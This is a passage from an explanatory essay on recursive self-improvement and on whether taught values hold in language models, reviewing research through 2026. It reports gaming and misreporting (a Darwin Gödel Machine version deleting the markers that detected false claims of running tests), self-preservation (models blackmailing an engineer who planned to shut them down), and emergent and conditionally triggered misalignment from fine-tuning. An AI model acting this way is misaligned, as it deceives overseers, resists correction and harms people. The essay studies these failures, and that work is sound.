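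Hanson objected, citing the history of tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries, and he asked what would persuade an investor to believe in it. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

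Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse does not design better mice. He argued that if a computer gives its user a 10 per cent advantage on some problems, k is well below 1. He said it would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson doubted the 10 per cent figure and asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive. They disagreed partly about what "recursive" means, but also about where improvements come from. The development of language models supports Hanson on the second point, because it has depended on many small changes by many people.

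### AM, EURISKO and the bootstrap fallacy

People had been trying to build self-improving programs for decades by then. Douglas Lenat wrote the best-known ones. His AM, from the mid-1970s, started with about a hundred simple ideas from set theory and some rules of thumb for finding interesting variations on them. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and then made few new discoveries. Lenat and John Seely Brown later traced the early success to AM's programming language, Lisp. Short Lisp expressions often correspond to sensible mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often gave another good one. As AM's definitions grew longer, fewer changes gave sensible results.

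In EURISKO, Lenat allowed the rules to change. Each rule was an object that other rules could inspect and edit, and some rules existed to improve others. EURISKO started with the advice to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat had it design fleets for the war game Traveller, and it won a national championship without having played a human before. Lenat pruned its rules as it ran and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win. One rule raised its own standing by adding its name to the list of discoverers of other, successful rules.

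EURISKO also stalled. Yudkowsky described its loop as more closed than any before it, but he blamed its failure on a lack of insight. He argued that it edited its rules blindly or by simple procedures, so each edit led to fewer than one further edit on average (k below 1). Lenat instead blamed a lack of knowledge.

Because of such failures, many researchers came to call unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall weighed the arguments on each side in 2007. Three of them support the label:

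- No known mind improves itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, and humans reach a fairly settled understanding of the world as they grow up.
- Every general learning program that people had tried to build either stayed within a narrow field or had to get its abilities from programmers.
- A learner needs some bias towards certain kinds of answer. The stronger the bias, the faster it learns, but the fewer things it can learn.

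Hall replied that the first two only generalise from systems that were not good enough. His counterexample was evolution, which searches and builds on what it finds, as AM did, and by the same reasoning should have stopped at single-celled life. So there must be some way to keep a search manageable as its products get more complicated, though nobody knew what it was.

Hall found the scientific community the most convincing evidence that improvement can continue indefinitely. A single scientist has a limited memory, gets set in their ways and dies, but science as a whole can try many biases and eventually finds one that suits the subject. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argued, they can build a community of such machines.

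This is a good answer to the argument about bias, but it shows less about speed. Science grew exponentially partly because the number of scientists did. A community of fixed size might progress more slowly as the easier discoveries run out. Hall himself expected a slow start, because unlimited feedback would need a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", since automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. Programming was in fact among the first skilled jobs that language models did well. Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would be at home in the world of code was more accurate, although the models learnt code by reading it, without a specially designed sense.

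### Programs that edit programs

Language models provide what AM and EURISKO lacked, which is a source of edits that usually make sense. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve, which uses its Gemini models for this purpose. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt, with their scores.
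3. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs each new version, and promising ones go into the database.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. The result closest to a seed AI was in Gemini's own training, where AlphaEvolve made one important calculation 23 per cent faster and shortened the whole training by about 1 per cent.

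This is a feedback loop, since a model helped make its successors cheaper to train, but the feedback is weak. In DeepMind's 2022 scaling formula, 1 per cent more training text reduces the part of the prediction error caused by limited training text by only about 0.3 per cent. A seed AI would need much larger returns.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in the same month, edits itself more directly. It is a coding assistant made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. At first it could only run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a version from an archive, favouring versions that score well and have few descendants. That version reads records of tasks it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The researchers' program tests the new version on programming tasks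 and adds it to the archive if it still works.

After 80 rounds the best version solved 50 per cent of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. On a second benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system did worse when the researchers kept the editor fixed, so that later versions did not become better at making changes, and when they kept only the newest version instead of an archive. The worse result with a fixed editor suggests that improving the editor helped, which is a small piece of evidence for real recursion.

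The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine stayed frozen throughout, as did the selection rule and the tests, which the researchers set themselves. The model probably mattered most. In the same month, Anthropic reported over 70 per cent on SWE-bench for new models with a simple set of tools. The comparison is rough because the Darwin Gödel Machine took only a sample of the tasks, but better-trained weights raised the score more than 80 rounds of rewriting the code around the old ones did. In the 2026 University of Illinois experiment, by contrast, the model could edit its weights but kept no gains from one session to the next.

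One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated on a task to stop the model from claiming that it had run tests when it hadn't. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect false claims. EURISKO's self-promoting rule had done something similar forty years earlier.

Turing's comparison with evolution fits these systems closely:

| | Hereditary material | Who proposes changes | What judges them |
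|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's plan | structure of the child machine | experimenter | experimenter |
| EURISKO | rules of thumb | other rules, with Lenat pruning | scores, and Lenat |
| AlphaEvolve | marked parts of a program | frozen Gemini models | scoring program that a person wrote |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | code around a language model | the current version of the system | benchmark tests |

Turing wanted mutations to come from someone who could trace the cause of a weakness, and a language model that reads its own failed attempts does this to a modest extent. Judging the changes is harder to hand over to a machine. People choose every test for the systems in the last two rows, and both systems work only on problems where a program can score the answer.

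### AI work inside the laboratories

The largest outer loops are now inside the companies that train the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes rapid improvement in the relevant skills. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic points out that only evidence from inside the companies, not public tests like this one, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

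The most quoted internal figure is the share of Anthropic's code that its model Claude writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the figure in its headline, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher one for the same announcement. Either way, the share of code says little about the speed of research. Anthropic found that human review of the code had become the bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law:

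overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that a tool affects, and s is how many times faster the tool makes that work. If writing code took 30 per cent of a team's time and a model made it ten times faster, the team would work only about 1.4 times as fast overall, and the figure would still be about 1.4 if the model wrote code instantly.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure in a post on tracking the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but it does not mean that research is a quarter faster, because the projects Claude can lead may be the least important ones.

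Asking staff how much AI speeds up their work is not reliable either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may be no better at judging the effect. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before doing all of it. The toy laboratory with ten points of human work a round shows how this could happen, because at k = 0.9 it progresses ten times as fast as the people could alone.

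In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how close the real loop is to the threshold. They draw the influences on AI progress as a network and multiply the elasticities around each feedback loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models 1 per cent better raise research output by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more research output makes the next models 0.6 per cent better. The product is 0.3, so a 1 per cent gain leads to a further gain of 0.3 per cent, then one of 0.09 per cent, and the gains soon become negligible.

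Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loops are not currently strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad ability, since a system may keep improving at tests of AI research without improving much at other valuable work. This distinction matters for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved on the kind of task its tests selected for.

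*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the nuclear comparison to the same question. It defines a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles. A simplified version, which is not the paper's own model, shows the two forces at work:

growth rate of ability = c × (ability)^(a − b)

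The constant c sets the starting speed, a measures how strongly ability speeds up research, and b measures how quickly research gets harder. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15 per cent each time ability doubles. If the two values are swapped, it falls by about 13 per cent.

The paper's most useful point is that the speed of progress can mislead, because a system can pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, or progress rapidly without passing it. The length of each cycle also matters. Gains that grow by 10 per cent a cycle double in about seven cycles, which is under two years with 90-day cycles and more than seven years with annual ones.

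The laboratories seem to be in the third of the stages Yudkowsky described in 2002. Models do much of the work, but people's ideas still seem to drive most of the overall progress. If Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent means what it appears to mean, some of the work has reached the fourth stage. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency gains continue and people keep control of the direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more, and treats full recursive self-improvement as a separate scenario.

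### A loop with no single self

In these laboratories, one frozen model helps people build the next and does not rewrite itself. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected much the same in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that recursive improvement would be "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". He reasoned that if AI can gradually take over or speed up every human task, that includes the tasks people still do in AI research, so AI will speed up that research. The argument assumes that AI can do this for every task, but it doesn't require a machine that understands or modifies its own design.

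Drexler saw early examples in 2017. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to search for better network architectures and better rules for adjusting weights. People still had to define what the program could search through, and he expected new search spaces and basic innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He thought even narrow automation could greatly speed up the testing of people's ideas. AlphaEvolve fits this description well, since people mark the sections of code that it may change.

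He considered a self-transforming agent strictly harder to build than a collection of specialised tools, and so not on the shortest path to an intelligence explosion. He also thought developers would have little reason to want one. A translation service, for example, does not need the machinery for developing AI, and a stable product is easier to test before release. Developers do release stable products, but they have not followed his recommendation to keep development separate from application. Companies often use the same model they sell to the public to write their training code.

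Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter contains a possible reply. He argued that people solve hard problems in groups only because nobody can build one bigger human, and that a single human easily beats six chimpanzees. A single AI that held its entire design in mind might find coordinated changes that a group of separate tools would miss, much as a human designer finds changes that evolution cannot. Nobody has built such a system, so the comparison is untested.

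## What the teacher can see, and whether taught values hold

An experimenter can judge child machines by how well they learn without knowing how they work. Turing expected the teacher to know even less than the experimenter, and wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to partly predict what the pupil would do. He expected this ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine whose starting design was well tested.

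He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where a programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and succeeds only with a struggle. The teacher of a machine gives up that clarity. Turing did not consider this a defect, since he supposed that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of a calculation. Early in the same paper, he had wanted the word "machine" to include one that works even though its engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their methods were largely experimental, which is a fair description of a language model.

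A teacher who can only question a machine, without looking inside it, may learn very little about it. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict a new one. At two seconds a question, a thousand years of questioning would cover about 16 billion of the 10¹⁶ possible numbers, or fewer than two in a million. Turing presumably chose a program that was hard to predict, whereas a teacher pushes a pupil towards answers he expects. So a teacher can reasonably hope to predict some of a pupil's answers, but mainly to the kinds of question he has already asked.

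### The schoolmaster and the mechanic

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) made the teacher's ignorance a requirement. He wanted to entrust the machine to a competent schoolmaster who was interested in the project but "forbidden any detailed knowledge of the inner workings of the machine" (quoted in Proudfoot). The mechanic who built the machine could repair or reset it but could not take part in the teaching.

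The arrangement was meant to test the honesty of the mechanic who built the machine. A sceptic may suspect that the mechanic wrote the machine's clever answers beforehand. If someone who knows nothing about the machinery has taught it, the mechanic can't have known which answers to write. Turing added that the rule would not be used while the work was still experimental.

He also said in the talk that people could build a machine elaborate enough to do well on any given range of tests. He thought people could still recognize such a machine because it would keep making the same sort of mistake and be unable to correct itself or learn from argument. He therefore put more trust in watching a machine being taught than in examining it afterwards.

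Nobody enforces Turing's rule on language models, and the same company usually builds and teaches them. But their teachers still lack detailed knowledge of how they work, as the rule intended. Proudfoot applies Turing's phrase to the engineers of the robot Cog, who often didn't know quite what was going on inside it because so many other people had trained it. The builders of a language model can read every weight exactly, which no neurologist can do with a brain, and still not know what any particular weight does.

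### Reading a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is doing internally. They usually start from its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes a particular text, and seldom from its weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's smaller models, each layer represents each token with 4,096 activations, and any one of them typically helps encode many unrelated concepts.

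To get something readable, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + a₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, called a feature, and each a measures how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary for the Llama model has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active for a given token. Researchers guess what a feature stands for by reading the passages where it is most active. They can test the guess by adding a multiple of the feature to the activations while the model writes and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. They call this steering.

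In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used this method on four open models that had started giving malicious answers after fine-tuning on bad advice. They compared each model with a version fine-tuned on good advice and listed the 200 features whose activity differed most in each subject. From these they picked about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, such as features that responded to requests to get round a model's restrictions or to a mocking tone.

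The researchers then steered the well-behaved twins with the chosen features. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, one feature that responds to attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil" made 62 per cent of the answers malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice had never produced more than 35 per cent. As a check, they steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists. The random features made at most 0.2 per cent of answers malicious on average, while the chosen ones averaged between 2 and 5 per cent.

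So the descriptions of features contain some information. But only a fifth of the chosen features had any such effect, and how much a feature had changed did not predict how strongly it would steer the model. Most of the features that had changed most had no obvious link to good or bad behaviour, and the researchers looked at only two or three layers in each model. This falls short of the programmer's clear mental picture. A seed AI was supposed to have a picture closer to the programmer's, since Yudkowsky's 2002 definition requires the system to understand what each piece of its code contributes to its intelligence.

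### The argument of the detached lever

A teacher who sees this little has to trust that the pupil will take a lesson the way he means it. Parents mostly can, but in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) Yudkowsky argued that people raising an AI could not. The title comes from a science-fiction show in which the heroes capture an enemy ship that can pass through solid objects, remove the lever that controls this ability, and gain the ability by fitting the lever to their own ship. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thought that typing the word "apple" into an AI's database was the same kind of mistake, and so was giving an AI kindly parents.

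His argument can be put in four premises:

1. Kind but occasionally strict parents tend to raise decent children because a child is born with a particular way of responding to such treatment.
2. A response that depends on the surroundings takes more machinery than a fixed one. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs whatever a permanently furry animal has, and also a way to sense cold and connect it to the fur.
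3. Natural selection built the child's responses over millions of years, and an AI will have nothing like them unless its programmers write them.
4. Programmers who knew how to write them would find it easier to make the AI kind whatever its upbringing.

So raising a machine like a child gives us no reason to expect it to have a child's values. For example, an AI that only wants to make as many paperclips as possible would still want that after being raised with love.

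The premise about inborn responses has good support. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can raise a fish as a Mormon, and that children who grow up among people speaking a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a language with a proper grammar. Soviet schools and posters did not produce selfless workers. The point about fur is also sound. People often forget it because they see upbringing vary from child to child, while the machinery that responds to it stays the same.

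The third premise is the weak one. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's response "would have to be explicitly programmed", which was reasonable for the AIs he had in mind in 2008. Pretraining is another possible source of such responses. A network that predicts human writing well has to predict what people do when someone is kind or cruel to them, which requires some internal machinery that corresponds to human responses. The network might still use that machinery only to describe people, and behave quite differently itself.

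The argument applies only indirectly to Turing, who wanted education to make the machine intelligent and said very little about making it good beyond teaching it to obey. Yudkowsky's essay also dismisses the idea of a blank machine that is ready to learn, calling the blank slate "a chimera". Language models are evidence against him on that narrower point, since a short program and random weights turned out to be enough to start from, given enough text.

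### Bad code and bad character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task could change its behavior elsewhere in ways nobody intended. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the reply did not mention. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly, some answers recommended crimes and others praised Nazis. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

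The rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20 per cent of answers on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. In a control experiment, the code was nearly the same but the requests explained that it was for a security course, and the misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model had apparently learnt less from the code than from what it implied about whoever would write it.

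In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, along with right and wrong answers. Only the models fine-tuned on wrong answers became broadly malicious. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model trained only on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

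Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. This result is more informative. A reward carries very little information, as Turing noted, so the rewards could hardly have described a whole malicious character. The researchers suggest that training drew on something already present in the model. Some of the models' written reasoning mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" or the name AntiGPT, which supports this.

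The effect has held up in other laboratories, though unevenly. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then had each model answer eight unrelated questions 30 times. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5 per cent for the models trained on good advice. Like most researchers in this area, they counted an answer as misaligned if a second language model scored it below 30 out of 100 for good behaviour and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

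Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models, fine-tuning each on 13 collections of bad examples. They tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. For each kind they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

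so a model that goes from misbehaving 10 per cent of the time to 55 per cent has a shift of 0.5. The average shift ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, a French model, down to 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts barely shifted. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so part of its score may be plain incompetence. The near-zero result may have a technical cause too, since the fine-tuning method reached only part of that model's unusual architecture.

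They also found that the rates quoted above can miss misbehaviour. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on the insecure code gave a score of zero on those questions, averaged over the eight models, but raised discrimination by 0.18, which a teacher who asked only those questions would have missed.

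### Where the response comes from

Yudkowsky's argument fits these experiments in one respect, since the model did not respond to the lesson as a human child would. A student who picks up careless programming habits does not normally start recommending bank robbery. But the argument would also lead us to expect the machinery behind the model's response to be missing. It seems instead to have been there before the lesson, although no programmer had written it.

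Nadaf looked for it in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model before any fine-tuning on bad examples. He had the model read the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions. The overlap between subjects averaged 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions.

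Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. He also tried three ways of cutting the directions out of the weights after fine-tuning, but the model remained misaligned each time.

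This is strong evidence about one model, from one researcher. The cure also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so it is of little use as a teaching method. The model's developers had already fine-tuned it, and the experiment can't show whether the directions came from that fine-tuning or from the pretraining text. In Nadaf's runs with insecure code, training on code labelled as educational did slightly more harm than training on unlabelled code. The rates were low in both cases, but the model may infer intent less reliably than the original experiment suggested.

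Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's state before narrow fine-tuning matters, since its activations on the test questions at that point helped to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. Vetter and colleagues traced the features that cause misbehaviour back to a million web documents, where they were most active in stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The subject matter alone was not enough, so either the form of an answer or the model-written phrasing must have mattered.

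### A reformed pupil

A teacher who finds that a lesson has gone wrong would naturally try another, and at first this seems to work well. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on about 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour caused by earlier training on insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested such repairs more closely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when nine tenths of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Then they asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as text inside a Python program, which made the request look a little like the training examples. This time, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned even when only a fifth of the training examples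 were insecure code.

In another version, the researchers trained models on recipes that were poisonous only when the dish contained fish. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. A model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations also remained misaligned on questions related to code.

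A third repair, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples a statement that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that the model has less reason to conclude that it is a bad character. This prevented misbehaviour on ordinary questions, but repeating the statement after training brought it back. So did some harmless statements of a similar form, including ones with the opposite meaning. Dubiński and colleagues still think these repairs are worth making, because they lower the rate of misbehaviour even when the cue is present.

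Turing's schoolmaster, who judges the machine only by its behavior, would have passed all of these models. Turing recognized that a machine might do well on a set of tests for the wrong reasons, though he had a dishonest mechanic in mind. He expected conversation to expose such a machine, but it exposes these models only when someone mentions fish.

### Teaching the reasons

There is also evidence that models learn ordinary human norms from text, along with villainous characters. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose developers had left out the safety training and rewarded it for answering every request. It scored 7 per cent for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general malice. It had been trained to be helpful, so its good conduct cannot all have come from text. But it generally did not recommend bank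 robbery, although nobody had trained it not to.

Developers can build on this by teaching principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model working as an office assistant learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of conversations, and the researchers concluded that in these unfamiliar office scenarios Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. The misbehaviour was worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

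They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three kinds of test:

| Added training | Amount of text | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with reasons, in greater quantity | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
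| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct had surprisingly little effect on their own, but reasons had a large effect. The last row is better evidence of generalisation than the others, because in those conversations the person is the one tempted, and the AI only gives advice. Claude had checked and rewritten each reply against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the principles the company wants Claude to follow. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

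In a further experiment they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents did not concern blackmail, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, found a similar effect on a smaller scale. They trained small add-ons to a model on synthetic documents consistent with a constitution, with no harmful requests in the training data, and the model became better at resisting attempts to talk it into harmful answers. Strengthening the add-on increased this resistance but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

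Donald Michie, in a remark Proudfoot quotes, wanted a machine that people could teach "both by example and by precept". The Anthropic results suggest that precept works better than example, at least for a model already trained on a lot of text. They also count against Yudkowsky's third premise. Nobody wrote code that makes Claude respond to an account of good character by behaving accordingly. Claude acquired that response through training on human writing, and its developers then made use of it.

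The results have limits, some of which Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. The company was testing its own models with its own tests, and a blackmail rate of 19 per cent is still high. Training on examples very close to the tests raised the test scores without improving broader measures of conduct, so a good score can mislead. After training, models also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they had learnt the character partly as a fact about someone else. The researchers don't claim that the method would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI unsolved.

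Yudkowsky could reply that a model may know exactly how a kind person would act, and usually act that way, without its behaviour depending on kindness. The fish recipes show how much a model's behaviour can depend on an accidental cue. These experiments don't settle the question, because they measure only what a model writes or does in a test. Interpretability might eventually help, but current methods find only some of the features that change a model's behaviour, which is not enough to establish what a model wants, if it wants anything.

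### "Grown, not crafted"

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe current AIs as grown, not crafted. They argue that engineers understand the program that adjusts the weights but not the weights it produces.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares concede a good deal to Turing's picture. Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter had expected designers to work out the parts of a mind and how they fit together. The book accepts that people have made very capable machines without doing so, by starting from a simple program and training it, and that the makers know little of what goes on inside. Turing described both the method and the ignorance in 1950. Yudkowsky and Soares now agree with him about how such machines come into being, but they treat the makers' ignorance as a reason to stop, whereas Turing treated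 it as a normal feature of teaching.

They do not concede that growing a machine is like bringing up a child. Plants are grown too, and most of a model's growing happens in pretraining, where no teacher is present. They also keep the conclusion of the 2008 essay, but for different reasons. The essay said that a machine would lack the right response because nobody had programmed it in. The book says that training rewards behavior, and that many different inner drives can produce the same behavior during training but different behavior in new circumstances. It compares this with human beings, whom evolution shaped to seek out energy-rich food and who went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners.

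The new version of the argument is harder to dismiss, because it allows for everything that language models have learnt from human writing. The fish recipes are a small example of trained conduct failing outside the tests. In the advice conversations, trained conduct held up in situations that the training did not cover, which the book's argument gives no particular reason to expect. Neither experiment involved a system able to do what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Turing never claimed that a good education would give a machine good values. He expected taught machines to take control at some stage, and in that talk he did not suggest that a better schoolmaster could prevent it.
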